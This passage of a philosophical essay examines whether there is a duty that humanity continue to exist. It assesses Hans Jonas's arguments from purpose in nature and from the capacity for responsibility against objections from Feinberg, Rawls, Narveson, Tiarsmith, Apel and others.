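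### Replies from Feinberg, Rawls and Narveson

The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in a 1974 essay that unborn generations do have rights against us. He thought that a being can have rights if it can have interests, and that we know some of the interests later people will have, such as clean air. These rights are contingent on those people coming to exist. If we can count on their existence, we have to take their rights into account now, just as someone who hides a bomb in a school with a ten-year timer endangers children who may not have been conceived yet.

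Feinberg did not extend this to a right to be born. Tiarsmith quotes him as saying that future generations have "no actual interest" in "simply coming into being", and that he can think of no other reason to give them such a right. He also considered a case much like Childlessness, in which everybody agrees to stop having children. He was inclined to call the end of the species a tragedy that violated no one's rights, and so conceded the main premise of Jonas's argument.

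It is hard to see how Feinberg could have gone further and granted merely possible people a right to exist. If they had such a right, a couple with two children would have violated the rights of every other child they could have had, and no one could avoid violating such rights on an enormous scale. The right would also require as many people as possible, whereas Jonas asked only that there be a humanity.

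Other philosophers extend the rights of future people by changing the test for harm. They ask whether an action leaves a person below some *threshold* of decent conditions, rather than worse off than she would otherwise have been. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry discusses at length where to set the threshold. Under this test, the woman in the ruined world can complain even though a better policy would have prevented her birth, and the count for Ruin returns to ten billion. If the threshold includes some degree of self-government, the selected population may have a complaint too, provided its members are still the sort of beings that can have a right to it. This is a serious answer to Parfit, and it weakens Jonas's argument from contented descendants. It does not affect the argument from the missing claimant, because in Childlessness no one falls below the threshold. A constitution that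 gives future generations legal rights does not affect that argument either.

One could also give the right to humanity as a whole, much as international lawyers give rights to a people or a nation. Humanity exists now, so the right would have a holder. But every member of humanity has agreed to Childlessness. If their agreement waives the right, no one has violated it. If it doesn't, the right binds all living people against their wishes and for the sake of no one in particular, which makes it hard to distinguish from a duty to the idea of Man.

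The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits John Rawls with the first systematic discussion of obligations to future people within a theory of justice. Rawls started from an imagined choice rather than from the rights of the unborn. In it, people choose principles for their society from behind a *veil of ignorance*, which hides their own place in that society from them. They all belong to one generation but do not know which. Rawls saw that if they cared only about themselves, they would choose to save nothing. Earlier generations have either saved for them or not, and nothing they choose now can change that, whereas anything they save for later people leaves less for themselves.

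To avoid this result, Rawls assumed that the people choosing care about their immediate descendants and that they must choose a rule they would want earlier generations to have followed. They then accept a *just savings principle*, which requires each generation to pass on enough for the next to maintain just institutions. Tiarsmith objects that Rawls can show that people ought to save for later generations only by presupposing that there ought to be later generations. This slightly overstates the problem, because Rawls assumes that people have descendants and care about them, which is an assumption about their feelings, not their duties. But his argument does not apply to people who have no descendants and want none. He also declined to imagine an assembly of everyone who *could* live, whose members might have voted in favour of being born. Rawls does not refute Jonas's point, because he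 was asking what each generation should save for the next rather than whether there should be a next generation.

In "Utilitarianism and New Generations" (1967), Jan Narveson asked, as Jonas did, whether there is any moral reason for humanity to continue, and he answered no. He argued that utilitarians ought to make people happy, but that this does not commit them to producing more people to increase happiness. If a couple decide against having a child who would have been happy, they have reduced no one's happiness, whereas if they have a child who is bound to be wretched, that child suffers. So there can be a duty not to have a child, but there is no duty to have one merely because it would be happy. Narveson allowed that people might prefer a universe with human beings in it, but he did not regard this preference as a moral reason.

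Narveson therefore agrees with Jonas that no one can complain of not having been born, but he draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks a moral reason has to concern what happens to somebody, so if no one is worse off in Childlessness, no one has done anything wrong, and the zero in the table is correct. Jonas thinks it is obvious that there must be a humanity, so he concludes that some duties are not owed to anybody.

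The argument from the missing claimant cannot settle which of them is right. It shows that if people have a duty to see that humanity continues, that duty cannot rest on the rights of future people. People who think it wrong to burn the old violin already reject Narveson's assumption, but they may do so because the violin is beautiful or rare. They would need a separate reason to believe that humanity's existence has a value of its own. Tiarsmith replies to Narveson that nobody can consistently consider a moral principle binding and not care whether anyone is left to follow it, but this claim also needs a defence.

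Being able to imagine something, such as a unicorn, does not usually create a duty to bring it into existence. Jonas recognised that he had to show why the idea of Man is different. He thought only metaphysics could do this, by explaining why it is better that there should be something than nothing. In the same sentence where he denies that the non-existent have any claim to exist, he concedes that an obligation towards them is hard to justify in theory, and perhaps impossible to justify without religion.

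## From purpose in nature to a duty that humanity exist

Jonas still tried to do without religion. In the middle chapters of the 1979 book he starts from plants and animals and argues his way to a duty that there be human beings. The argument has six premises and a conclusion:

1. Living things have purposes of their own.
2. The capacity to have purposes is *good in itself*: its value does not depend on anyone's wanting, needing or choosing it.
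3. What is good in itself ought to be.
4. If such a good is vulnerable, and in the power of someone who can recognise it, that person has a duty to preserve it.
5. Human freedom is the highest form of the capacity for purpose, so humanity comes first among the goods people must preserve.
6. Modern technology has put humanity's existence in human power.
7. People therefore have a duty to see that humanity continues to exist.

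The bomb and the damage to the biosphere support the sixth premise, and few critics dispute it. They dispute nearly everything else.

### Living things and their purposes

Jonas had prepared the first premise in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), which he considered his most important philosophical work, according to *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014). The argument starts from metabolism. A stone lasts by keeping the same matter, while an organism lasts by replacing its matter. The organism takes in food, air or light, builds some of this into its body and gets rid of the rest, and it dies if this exchange stops. Because its form doesn't depend on any particular portion of matter, it has a kind of freedom that the stone lacks, but it also needs to keep finding more matter. Jonas called this combination "needful freedom", a phrase central to *Deriving "Ought" from "Is"*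 (Farrell, 2010), a defence of his ethics.

A candle flame also lasts only by taking in new matter, so this exchange alone does not show purpose. But a flame does nothing to get more wax when its supply runs low, whereas a plant turns its leaves to the light and a hungry animal looks for food. Jonas concluded that an organism's own existence is a "concern" for it, because that existence can always end.

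People also ascribe purposes to things that have none of their own, and Jonas used two artefacts, a clock and a court of law, to show the difference. Telling the time is part of the idea of a clock, whereas pulling someone out of the mud is not part of the idea of a stick, even if somebody uses one for it. Still, the purpose of telling the time belongs to the clock's maker and owner, not to the clock. People also founded the court for a purpose, to administer justice, but it works only if the judges themselves aim at justice, whereas the parts of a clock need no aims. If the judges all began selling their verdicts, it would be a court only in name. Jonas therefore held that the court has its purpose in a way the clock does not.

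An organism is not like a clock, because nobody made it to serve a purpose, and it is not like a court, because it doesn't get its purposes from members who have wills of their own. If it has purposes at all, they belong to it. (One can ask the same about any machine more complicated than a clock.)

To show that organisms do have purposes, Jonas started from human beings and worked backwards. A woman walks to the station to catch a train, and her wish to catch it moves her legs. Jonas thought that a theory on which such wishes are idle by-products of brain processes explains away what everyone knows from experience. But human beings are descended from simpler animals, and purpose never entered that history from outside. Jonas therefore took the human case as evidence of what nature as a whole is like, according to the Center for Humans and Nature's *Life and the Ethics of Responsibility*.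 Theis recounts one of his intermediate cases, a cat that lies in wait for a mouse, jumps on it, kills it and eats it. The cat has no plan, but it feels hungry because its body lacks food, and the feeling sets off behaviour its body is built for. Jonas argued that if the bodily process is what really drives the cat, the purpose must already be in that process to have any effect.

The fact that something developed gradually does not show that it was there from the start. Water is wet, though no single molecule of it is. Jonas replied that he could not conceive how striving could have emerged from something with no striving in it, but that may only be a limit on what we can conceive. He also wavered about whether purpose extends to nonliving matter. Theis points out that in the 1979 book Jonas allows that life may have begun by pure chance, while in a later essay he attributes a latent subjectivity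 to matter from the beginning. Theis thinks it makes no sense to speak of purposes in bare matter, but Jonas's argument needs them only in organisms.

A more serious problem is that "purpose" can mean either that an organism has a goal or that something matters to it. The biologist Ernst Mayr explained goal-directed behaviour by stored information that guides a process towards an end. In that sense, a bacterium swimming towards sugar has a goal, but it doesn't follow that anything matters to the bacterium in the way that catching the train matters to the woman. Jonas thought that some inner concern exists at every level of life, even in plants. A biologist can accept the goal without accepting the concern, but the concern is what makes it tempting to say that something of value is at stake.

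### Between "is" and "ought"

Purposes set standards for what is good or bad. A blunt knife is bad for cutting and a drought is bad for a tree, whatever the person judging them prefers. Jonas inferred that the world has values because it has purposes. But these values are relative to a purpose. Arsenic is good for poisoning a rival, but that gives nobody a reason to hope the poisoning succeeds. Jonas saw this difficulty. The philosopher Lawrence Vogel (2017) recalls in *Evolution and the meaning of being* that Jonas worried about a nihilist who admits that creatures everywhere value their own lives, yet doubts whether the "whole toilsome and terrible drama" is worth the trouble.

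The nihilist can appeal to David Hume, the Scottish philosopher who complained in 1740 that writers on morals move from what is to what ought to be without explaining how. Many philosophers have since held that no such inference is valid. A fox tries to stay alive, but this fact alone gives no one a duty to help it.

Jonas replied that the ban on deriving an "ought" from an "is" assumes that nature contains no values. Modern physics leaves purpose and value out of its descriptions, and if those descriptions are complete, no "ought" follows from them. But the claim that they are complete is metaphysical, and no experiment has established it. *The Imperative of Responsibility* treats the ban as one of two modern dogmas. The other is that there is no metaphysical truth. Jonas answered it in the same way, by arguing that anyone who says only science yields truth is making a claim about knowledge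 that science can't test.

This is a good reply to someone who dismisses the project in advance, but it doesn't supply the premise that Jonas needs. Hume's point is that an "ought" can't be inferred from premises that don't provide one. If nature does contain value, a full description of it would include that value, and a duty might follow. But someone must first show that the value is there, and the purposes of organisms don't show it by themselves. Tiarsmith similarly argues that the ban doesn't depend on any particular view of nature, and would hold even if nature were full of purposes. Farrell sides with Jonas. He thinks that Kant and the utilitarians offer principles without goals to apply them to, and that ethics has to get its idea of a good life from biology. That may be a reason to want to derive ethics from nature, but it doesn't show that this can be done.

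### Is the capacity for purpose good in itself?

To get from purpose in nature to a duty, Jonas relied on what he called an ontological axiom, a basic claim about being. He granted that particular purposes can be good or bad, but wrote that the capacity to have any purposes at all is "infinitely superior to any purposelessness of being". He thought we grasp this intuitively. He wasn't sure whether the axiom is true just because of what its words mean, and he did not claim to prove it, but he offered an argument against people who deny it.

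Someone who denies that having purposes is good would have to hold something like the doctrine of nirvana, as Jonas understood it, on which it is better to be free of all purposes. But anyone who seeks this freedom has made it a purpose, and so affirms the value of having a purpose even while rejecting it.

At most, this argument shows that the opponent is inconsistent, and his view could still be true. A smoker who lectures on the dangers of smoking is inconsistent too, but smoking is still dangerous. The seeker of nirvana may not even be inconsistent. He can regard his last purpose as worth having only because it leads to having none, just as a doctor may work to eradicate a disease in the hope that nobody will ever have to do such work again. The argument also does not apply to somebody who does not seek such a state but simply sees no reason to think a universe with purposes is better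 than one without.

Jonas conceded part of this in an endnote, where he called the axiom "somewhat of an argumentum ad hominem". He meant that it exploits people's spontaneous preference for one of two logically possible alternatives. He added that this bias might restore the balance in a matter theorists had long neglected. Dinneen takes the endnote as a hint that Jonas was fitting his argument to his audience out of political urgency, though he admits the note is hard to interpret. A simpler reading is that Jonas knew he had no further premises to offer for the axiom.

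Earlier in the book, Jonas had tried another argument, which *Responsibility to Others in the Future* reconstructs. Only something that exists can have value, so if nothing existed, nothing would be good. Jonas acknowledged that nothing would be bad either, but he held that existence is preferable to nothingness simply because it is open to the difference between good and bad. Someone who expects the bad to outweigh the good will see no advantage in this openness. Theis concludes that Jonas never proves that being is better than non-being, and that his theory of value remains a postulate.

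In a related objection from 2001, the philosopher Vittorio Hösle argued that being makes evil actions possible as well as good ones, so we cannot use it to distinguish them. Tiarsmith applies this to the capacity for purpose, which a torturer has as much as a nurse. He suggests that the capacity may be valuable only as a means, because no one can act rightly without it.

Jonas can partly answer this objection. He uses the capacity for purpose only to argue that there should be beings who have purposes, not to distinguish good purposes from bad. A person can likewise be glad that human beings are able to speak and still disapprove of lies. But if the capacity were good because of the good things people do with it, he would have to subtract the bad things, and the duty that humanity exist would depend on the balance. Jonas says the generations should continue even if wickedness and misery persistently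 prevail. He therefore needs the capacity to be good apart from all its uses, and his only support for this is the intuition.

### From a good to somebody's duty

The third premise is less controversial, because Jonas uses it to explain what he means by good in itself. If a thing is good regardless of what anyone wants, then it is better that it exist, and in that sense it *ought to be*. This does not yet require anyone to do anything. On Jonas's view, it was already good that whales existed when no creature on earth could recognise that it was good.

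An *ought-to-do* arises only when someone can recognise the good, the good can be harmed, and its fate is within that person's power. Nobody, for example, has a duty to preserve the Andromeda galaxy, however splendid it is. Jonas added that people will not act unless they also feel responsible, but Theis stresses that this feeling is not the basis of the duty.

Jonas put the good first because he thought that a good people create by choosing it can't bind them, since they could always choose differently. Tiarsmith doubts that this argument from being achieves anything. If an unforeseeable comet destroyed humanity, something that ought to be would be lost, just as if people had destroyed humanity themselves, but nobody would have done wrong. Jonas can distinguish the two cases only by bringing in human power, so Tiarsmith thinks the question was about permissible action all along and belongs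 to ethics, not metaphysics.

But suppose that astronomers see the comet a hundred years ahead. Tiarsmith accepts that people would have to try to stop it, if they have a duty to ensure that humanity continues. They would have no such duty if it were heading for a lifeless rock. The action needed might be the same in both cases, but the value of what the comet would hit differs. Jonas's ought-to-be is meant to capture that value. He may not have shown that humanity has it, but the distinction is useful.

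The fourth premise also seems to cover far too much. Jonas wrote that every living thing "is its own end", and that the good makes its demand on us whenever an instance of it comes into our power. A woman who takes an antibiotic has billions of bacteria in her power. They are vulnerable, and on Jonas's account they have purposes, so the premise seems to give her a duty to preserve each of them.

Jonas accepted that living things survive by using other living things, and he was more concerned about species than about single organisms. He argued, for example, that people must stop killing off the great whales, even if this requires some sacrifice. Tiarsmith interprets him as saying that people have such duties only where their own actions threaten the good, so they needn't rescue every species that is losing out to its competitors. The problem is that people often have the power to save a species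 they did nothing to endanger, such as a beetle losing out to a rival beetle.

A better answer is to rank purposes, as Jonas suggested, so that more sophisticated ones count for more. The woman may then have some reason to spare the bacteria, but her own health easily outweighs it. This removes the absurdity, provided that other considerations can override most duties to organisms. Much then depends on the ranking, which Jonas never worked out.

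### Why humanity comes first

Without a ranking of purposes, the argument supports only a duty that there be life. Beetles have purposes and would go on having them after humans died out. Many other species might do better without us. So if there is to be a duty that humanity in particular exist, human freedom must be worth more than the purposes of beetles.

Jonas described an ascending scale of freedom among living things. A plant is in direct contact with what it needs. An animal has to cross a distance to reach it, so it perceives, desires and moves. Human beings can imagine things that are not there, think about the world as a whole, set themselves goals that instinct doesn't supply, and recognise that other creatures have purposes. Human freedom is therefore the highest on the scale, and also the most dangerous, because people can use it to destroy themselves and much else. For both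 reasons Jonas called man "the first object of his duty", in a passage that Vogel quotes.

Against this, Vogel cites the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who denied that evolution has any upward direction. Natural selection fits organisms to their local surroundings, and a degenerate parasite may be as well adapted as a wily carnivore. Jonas can accept that, because he ranks organisms by freedom and range of experience, not by how well adapted they are. But then he needs to explain why more freedom is better. His axiom is that having purposes is better than having none. It doesn't rank complicated purposes above simple ones. Humans may also be biased on this question, because their own purposes are complicated.

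Jonas had a stronger reason, which does not depend on complexity. After saying that every living thing is its own end, he adds that man has no advantage over the others in this respect, except that man alone can also be responsible for them. In his later work, Jonas made this capacity the starting point of a separate argument.

### The newborn

Jonas did not want to depend on an axiom alone, so he looked for a case in which anyone can see a fact and a duty together. He found it in a newborn baby, whose mere breathing, he wrote, addresses an "ought" to the people around it to take care of it. "Look and you know," he wrote. The newborn meets his conditions for a duty to an extreme degree, because it will soon die if no one looks after it and the adults in the room are able to do so. Jonas meant that a person who takes in the baby's situation sees at once that someone must help, without the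 baby asking for anything or the person applying a general principle.

*Responsibility to Others in the Future* objects that some people may feel no responsibility when faced with a newborn, and that if even one such person existed, Jonas's theory would lack universal validity. This asks too much of the theory, since some people can't tell red from green and there are still red things. However, a colour-blind person can use an instrument to check what others see, while a person who sees no claim in a newborn has only other people's word for it, because no instrument detects such a claim.

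A follower of Hume would say instead that the onlooker already believes one ought to help the helpless, and brings this belief to the scene without noticing. A newborn rat breathes as hard as a human baby and is just as helpless, but few people who find one think they ought to raise it. If purpose and vulnerability were all that mattered to the onlooker, he would respond to the rat in the same way. Jonas could say that the rat's claim is weaker, but then he would again be relying on his ranking.

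An essay from the Center for Humans and Nature defends Jonas against the charge that he reads his own views into experience. It argues that philosophers should test theories against first-hand experience, and that a critic who distrusts such experience is relying on a rival theory, which may be no better founded. This argument has some force, because most people are surer that somebody must feed the baby than of any principle about "is" and "ought". The example is therefore good evidence that people have duties they never agreed to. It is weaker evidence for Jonas's explanation of these duties, because Kantians, utilitarians and believers in a baby's rights also think that somebody must feed it.

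### Parents and statesmen

Jonas took parents' responsibility for their child as the original model of responsibility. Parents don't negotiate it with the child and cannot resign from it. It covers everything from the child's food to its education, and it allows no breaks, because the child's life goes on even when its parents are tired. It also concerns the future, since parents are supposed to bring up someone who can take on responsibilities in turn. The relation is *non-reciprocal* because the parents are bound to a baby who can give nothing in return.

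Jonas's other model was the statesman, who takes on responsibility by choice. He seeks power over people to use it for them, or at least he should. Though he doesn't know most of them and acts through institutions, Jonas found that his responsibility has the same three features of being comprehensive, continuous and directed to the future. But a child grows up, while a political community has no adult form to grow into, and the statesman can't learn from any law of history what it will become. His minimum duty, as Theis reports it, is to do nothing that would prevent people like himself from appearing later, which means leaving room for others to act responsibly after him.

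Theis finds much of this too general to be useful. The claim that a statesman should look after people's lives and help them to live well is true but trivial. Citizens, unlike babies, can argue with the person who looks after them and vote him out. So the comparison doesn't justify a government in treating adults as infants, and it is most helpful for people who can't speak for themselves, such as young children or later generations.

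### From the newborn to humanity

Unlike future people, the newborn already exists. For Jonas, a child becomes an end in itself only once it exists, so a couple who decide against having a child are not ignoring a breathing newborn. A neglected baby is also a victim, so the duty to look after it is owed to the baby, and is therefore a directed duty. The example shows that someone can have a duty without getting anything in return, but not that a duty can be owed to no one.

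Jonas tried to connect the two cases by writing that humanity begins anew with every child, so responsibility for a child also involves responsibility for humanity's continuation. Humanity can continue only if people have children, but that does not show that it ought to continue. Farrell adds that Jonas modelled political responsibility on parenthood but left sexual reproduction out of his theory of human nature, a gap that Farrell thinks a defender of Jonas has to fill.

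Jonas has a stronger argument if he treats humanity as something that already exists. It is alive and vulnerable, and its survival is in the power of its present members. Ending it would then be more like destroying a thing than like failing to create one. A language, for example, lasts only as long as new people learn it. If its speakers stop teaching it to their children, they end something that exists, although no future speaker can complain of being deprived. On this view, the statesman is a better model than the parent, because he is responsible for a community that already exists and will come to include people not yet born.

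This gives the duty an existing object, but Jonas valued organisms because they strive to keep going, and humanity as a whole has no metabolism. Individual people do, but in Childlessness, where everyone freely agrees to have no children, each of them still lives a full life. Humanity is more like the law court, which has a purpose only because its members have adopted it. If all the judges agree that the court's work is done and close it, they do not frustrate any purpose of the court's. Similarly, if nobody wants successors, humanity no longer has the aim of continuing. So the comparison with a striving organism fails in the case for which Jonas needed his imperative.

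Jonas could reply that what matters is whether free beings exist, not whether humanity wants to go on. The old violin has no wish to survive either, yet many people think it would be wrong to burn it. On this view, the last generation lets something of great value disappear, whether or not its members mind. That position is coherent, but the example of the newborn no longer supports it, and neither does the fact that humanity exists today. Jonas has to rely instead on his claims that having purposes is better than having none and that human purposes matter most.

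### Does the duty need metaphysics?

Vogel asks whether Jonas should have staked so much on these claims. If people come to believe that only a good grounded in nature could justify caring about the future, and then find the argument for such a good unconvincing, they may conclude that nothing justifies it, which is the nihilism Jonas wanted to defeat. Vogel sketches what a follower of Heidegger might say instead: people already live among other people, places and things they care about, so they don't need to discover a purpose in matter first, and how life began has no bearing on what they should care about now. Vogel also cites the philosopher Charles Taylor, who believes that nature can make claims on people that are not merely their own projections, even though no rational order of the cosmos supports them.

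Vogel also suspects that Jonas has reintroduced religion into his argument. Jonas writes of nature's "intentions concerning us", and normally only a person has intentions. Jonas insisted that his imperative did not depend on theology, and Vogel allows that the source of purpose could lie in nature rather than in a creator. Vogel is not sure that responsibility for future generations needs a metaphysical first principle, but he doesn't think anyone has shown that Jonas was wrong to look for one.

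For most threats to humanity, it makes little difference who is right. A government that risks nuclear war endangers people now alive, who also care about what will happen to their children. They can object without relying on a theory of metabolism. Jonas thought his own readers had responded in much this way. In his memoirs, which Theis quotes, he attributed the book's enormous effect to a general feeling that something could go wrong with humanity, not to its philosophical foundations.

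The question does matter in Childlessness. The people there no longer care whether anyone comes after them, so an ethics that starts from what people care about gives them no reason to change their minds. Jonas was right that only a value independent of their wishes could give them one. But such a value need not come from biology. A person could judge that it would be very bad if there were no more free and responsible beings, and could be surer of this than of anything Jonas says about plants. Jonas's theory of nature might then help to explain the judgement without needing to justify it. But neither this person nor Jonas could say much to persuade someone like Narveson, who does not share the judgement.

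## The argument from the capacity for responsibility

In a late essay, "Toward an Ontological Grounding of an Ethics for the Future", Jonas tried a shorter argument for the same duty. His 1979 argument began with the purposes of living things and reached human beings only near the end. The essay starts from the capacity to take responsibility, which only human beings have, as far as anyone knows. If the later argument works, Jonas no longer has to rank beetles, whales and people by how sophisticated their purposes are.

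### Jonas's late argument

A woman on her way to an appointment sees a child fall into a pond. She can understand that the child needs help, weigh this against the appointment, and either wade in or walk on. Jonas counted both possibilities as part of the capacity for responsibility because, as *Responsibility to Others in the Future* explains, only a being that can understand such a demand, unlike a heron standing in the same pond, does wrong by ignoring it.

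The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Human beings are the only beings we know of that can take responsibility.
2. This capacity is a value, and of a higher kind than any value that existed before it.
3. Whoever has the capacity therefore has a duty to see that it does not disappear from the world.
4. It will disappear if there are no more human beings.
5. So human beings have a duty to see that there are human beings after them.

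People are normally responsible for something other than responsibility, such as a child, a patient or a ship. In the third step, Jonas makes responsibility "its own object" and says that having it obliges people "to continue their presence in the world". He had already written in the 1979 book that the possibility of there being responsibility comes first among the things people are responsible for. Böhler (2015), in *Hans Jonas und die Aufhebung der klassischen Philosophie*, quotes Jonas's explanation that earlier moralists had not mentioned this because every other commandment implicitly contained it, and only unusual circumstances such as the present ones forced anyone to spell it out.

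Jonas relied on intuition for the second step. He thought that people recognise the value of responsibility as soon as they consider it, but he admitted that this is not a proof. Tiarsmith objects that nobody can refute someone who lacks the intuition, so it is no better a justification than a preference. This goes too far, because a person can test an intuition against examples and find that he has to give it up, whereas no example could show that he was mistaken to prefer strawberry jelly to grape.

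The intuition is also easier to share than the 1979 book's axiom that having any purposes at all is better than having none. Someone may doubt that a planet of bacteria is better than a planet of bare rock, and still think that something important would be lost with the last being who could care about anything besides itself. But the capacity to take responsibility is equally the capacity to betray it, so Jonas still has to maintain that the capacity is good regardless of how people use it.

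The philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer thought Jonas was closer to Kant than he realised. Kant had held that people are simply aware of being under a moral law, and that nobody can derive this awareness, which he called a "fact of reason", from anything more basic. In a letter of April 1986, which Böhler quotes, Gadamer told Jonas that the givenness of responsibility was this same fact. He questioned whether Jonas's theory of being supported the fact independently or only redescribed it. If Gadamer was right, one could leave out the theory of being and start from the obligations people already have. Tiarsmith and the German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel (1922–2017) both tried this.

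### The preconditions of morality

After rejecting Jonas's arguments, Tiarsmith offers one of his own. He supposes that at least one moral principle, whether Kant's, the utilitarians' or some other, binds people whatever they want. Anyone who affirms such a principle must affirm it for the future as well as for today, because a principle that stopped applying next week would not be unconditionally valid. But nobody can follow a principle without being able to choose his own ends. If prior causes determined everything people did, it would make no sense to say that they ought to have acted otherwise.

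Tiarsmith concludes that whoever affirms a binding principle must also affirm a duty to preserve what it presupposes, namely beings who can choose. He rewords Jonas's imperative accordingly: people should act so that the effects are "compatible with the permanence of ethics". Human beings are such beings, so there is a duty to see that they continue to exist. (He avoids saying that they are the only ones.)

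This argument assumes less than Jonas's, because it treats the capacity to choose only as a condition of right action, not as something good in itself. Tiarsmith concedes that he has no reply to a nihilist, who denies from the start that morality binds us. His argument is aimed at people like Jan Narveson, who accept that morality binds us but deny any duty to ensure that humanity continues. Tiarsmith argues that they cannot hold both views. If it is a matter of taste whether there will be people, the same is true of whether there will be morality, and then it is unclear why anyone should obey morality now.

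### What people accept when they argue

Apel co-founded *discourse ethics*, the attempt to base morality on what people must already accept whenever they argue with one another. He had been working on an ethics of responsibility for the future at the same time as Jonas, and he responded to Jonas's book in an essay (Apel (1987), in *The problem of a macroethic of responsibility to the future*).

Burckhart (2012), in *Ethik der Verantwortung*, points out that even a plain assertion commits the speaker to giving reasons for it. A woman who tells a village meeting that the village should not sell its wood is claiming to be right, not ordering the others to agree, so she cannot consistently add that their objections don't count. Someone who argued that nobody owes anybody reasons would be offering the others a reason to believe this, and so would be doing what he says no one has to do. Discourse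 ethicists call this conflict between a claim and the act of making it a *performative contradiction*.

If the woman is right about the wood, her view should also withstand objections from people who are not at the meeting, such as those who live downstream. Apel therefore says that every arguer appeals to an *ideal communication community*, in which everyone affected could speak and only reasons would count. No actual meeting is like that. According to Usami (1995), in *責任倫理と討議倫理* ("Responsibility Ethics and Discourse Ethics"), Apel concludes that anyone who argues has already recognised a duty to take part in the actual community of arguers and help bring it closer to the ideal one. Like Gadamer, Apel connects this recognition with Kant's fact of reason.

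The duty that humanity exist then follows, because people cannot improve a community of arguers that does not exist. According to Usami, Apel accepts Jonas's thesis that there ought to be future generations, but only because he thinks people must preserve the community of those who argue.

In 1990, at a conference in Melbu, Norway, that Jonas attended, Apel applied this to a case very like Childlessness. Böhler recounts that Apel imagined everyone alive at some time agreeing to end humanity. Although Apel based morality on agreement, he held that even this unanimous decision would be illegitimate, because any actual agreement may be mistaken, and this one, once carried out, could never be revised.

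### The promising test

All three arguments start from norms that bind the people who exist and end with a demand that someone exist. The example of promising shows that such a demand does not follow automatically. Compare two statements:

- For every person, if that person makes a promise, he or she ought to keep it.
- There ought to be people who make promises.

The rule that promises ought to be kept can be true even if nobody ever makes a promise, and it does not imply that there ought to be promises. A society that gave up promising would not break the rule. If the last two people who made promises kept them all and then died, promising would end without anyone having done wrong.

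Narveson used promising to defend his view that a duty to make people happy does not require creating more people. People have a duty to keep their promises, but not to make more promises so that they can keep more. Tiarsmith replies that having no people is a special case because morality would end too, whereas a large population and a small one would each include a moral community. He is right about the difference, but he still has to show that it would be wrong to let morality end.

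His argument that it would be wrong depends on an ambiguity. Affirming a principle for the future can mean affirming that it will be valid then, or that there will be people to follow it. Tiarsmith needs the second claim but has argued only for the first. A ban on smoking in a lift is in force all night, even when the lift is empty, and it does not require that there be passengers. Likewise, someone who thinks lying is wrong can affirm this for the year 3000 by holding that anyone alive then ought not to lie, without claiming that there will be people then.

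His worry about taste has a similar answer, which is that a duty can be strict even if no one has to take it on. Most people are free to decide whether to become parents, for example, but once they have a child, they must feed it.

At one point Tiarsmith relies on a stronger premise, that every instance of ethical conduct is objectively valuable and ought to be preserved. This could support a demand that someone exist, since a world without people would lack something good. But if each kept promise is objectively valuable, two would seem better than one, and a large population of honest people better than a small one. Tiarsmith would need to explain why having some people is enough, rather than having as many as possible.

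Jonas's late argument faces the same test. In Childlessness, the last generation nurses its old people, looks after its animals and seals its mines. When the last person dies, responsibility disappears from the world, yet nobody has neglected a responsibility unless they had one to keep responsibility in existence. Whether they had it is the point in dispute, and calling responsibility "its own object" only asserts that they did. Jonas can support the claim with his second step, because if the capacity for responsibility has such a high value, people who can preserve it have a reason to do so. The argument passes the test with this premise but not without it. Jonas therefore still relies on an intuition about value, though a narrower and more plausible one than before.

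Apel does better, because his argument concerns what existing people do when they make the decision. The last generation claims that its decision is right, which implies that it could withstand every objection, but then ensures that no one will be left to object. Similarly, a scientist who published a result and destroyed the only instrument that could check it would be behaving badly, even if the result was correct.

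However, the scientist wrongs people who will rely on the result, and after Childlessness nobody will rely on anything. A claim can also be correct when no one is left to test it. If the last mathematician proves a theorem, her proof is sound if no objection to it *would* succeed. Besides, the last generation can go on discussing their decision for decades, and can reverse it as long as some of them can have children.

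Apel's argument gives them a strong reason to do so, and to distrust a hasty consensus on something irreversible. It does not show that the question must stay open forever. The question can stay open only while there are people to discuss it, and the rules for discussion don't require that such people exist, just as the rule about promises doesn't require that there be people who promise.

Apel could reply that the duty to approach an ideal community is a task that no generation can finish. But if a cathedral will take three hundred years to build, the masons will need successors to finish it, and whether they have a duty to train any still depends on whether the cathedral ought to be built.

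### Goods that outlast their guardians

Defenders of Jonas can object that promising is the wrong comparison. A promise ends when someone keeps it, but many responsibilities are for things that continue. A night nurse cannot go home at six in the morning if nobody has come to relieve her. Her patients still need care, so her duty to them includes seeing that another nurse takes over. Here, a norm that binds an existing person does require that there be someone after her.

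In a passage that Tiarsmith quotes, Jonas similarly calls man "the custodian of every other end-in-itself" that comes into his power. Whales and forests will outlast any one generation of custodians and will still be vulnerable. If people are responsible for them, those people seem to need successors. This is the best reply to the promising test because it starts from duties that many people already accept. It relies on the value of the things people look after, so it needs no special claim about the value of responsibility.

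But human beings are the main threat to many of these things. Tiarsmith cites a 2009 attempt by the Stockholm Resilience Centre to set safe limits for the earth as a whole. It covered nine kinds of pressure, including climate change, ocean acidification, the use of fresh water and the loss of species, and human activity contributes to all of them. If humanity died out, the great whales would lose their custodians but also the main threat to them. This makes humanity less like the nurse, because it could protect these things either by changing its behaviour or by ceasing to exist.

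Jonas himself saw humanity as a guardian that also does harm. In a short speech accepting an Italian prize for his book in 1993, six days before his death, he said that religion had once threatened people with a last judgement and that the tortured planet was now predicting one. He called on people to heed "the outcry of mute things" by curbing their powers over creation. He was demanding restraint, but someone who wanted humanity to die out peacefully could agree with everything he said about what people have done to the earth.

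Some goods do need people. Nobody else will read the books in a library or sing a song that exists only in performance. People have also created dangers, such as stores of radioactive waste, that someone ought to watch for the sake of other living things. Only a technical civilisation could do anything about certain natural dangers. Tiarsmith mentions an estimate that in 3.5 billion years the sun will be 40 per cent brighter, boiling the oceans and killing everything on earth. He infers that humanity might eventually have a duty to settle other planets. One could add that other species would escape only if people took them along.

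These cases give people some reason to have successors, but not the duty that Jonas wanted. The nurse may go home if her patients have all recovered, or if she turns out to have been infecting them. A duty to provide guardians for the sake of other goods likewise ends when those goods no longer need guardians, or when the guardians would do more harm than good. A last generation that spent its final decades dismantling reactors and restoring forests might leave the rest of nature safer than it found it. It would then have met its obligations as a guardian but still have violated Jonas's imperative.

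A supporter of Jonas may say that nature would then have no one who could appreciate it or answer for it. But the forests don't need anyone to do so for their own good, so anyone who thinks this a loss must value the presence of responsible beings for its own sake. That takes us back to the second step of Jonas's argument.

### What each side finds missing

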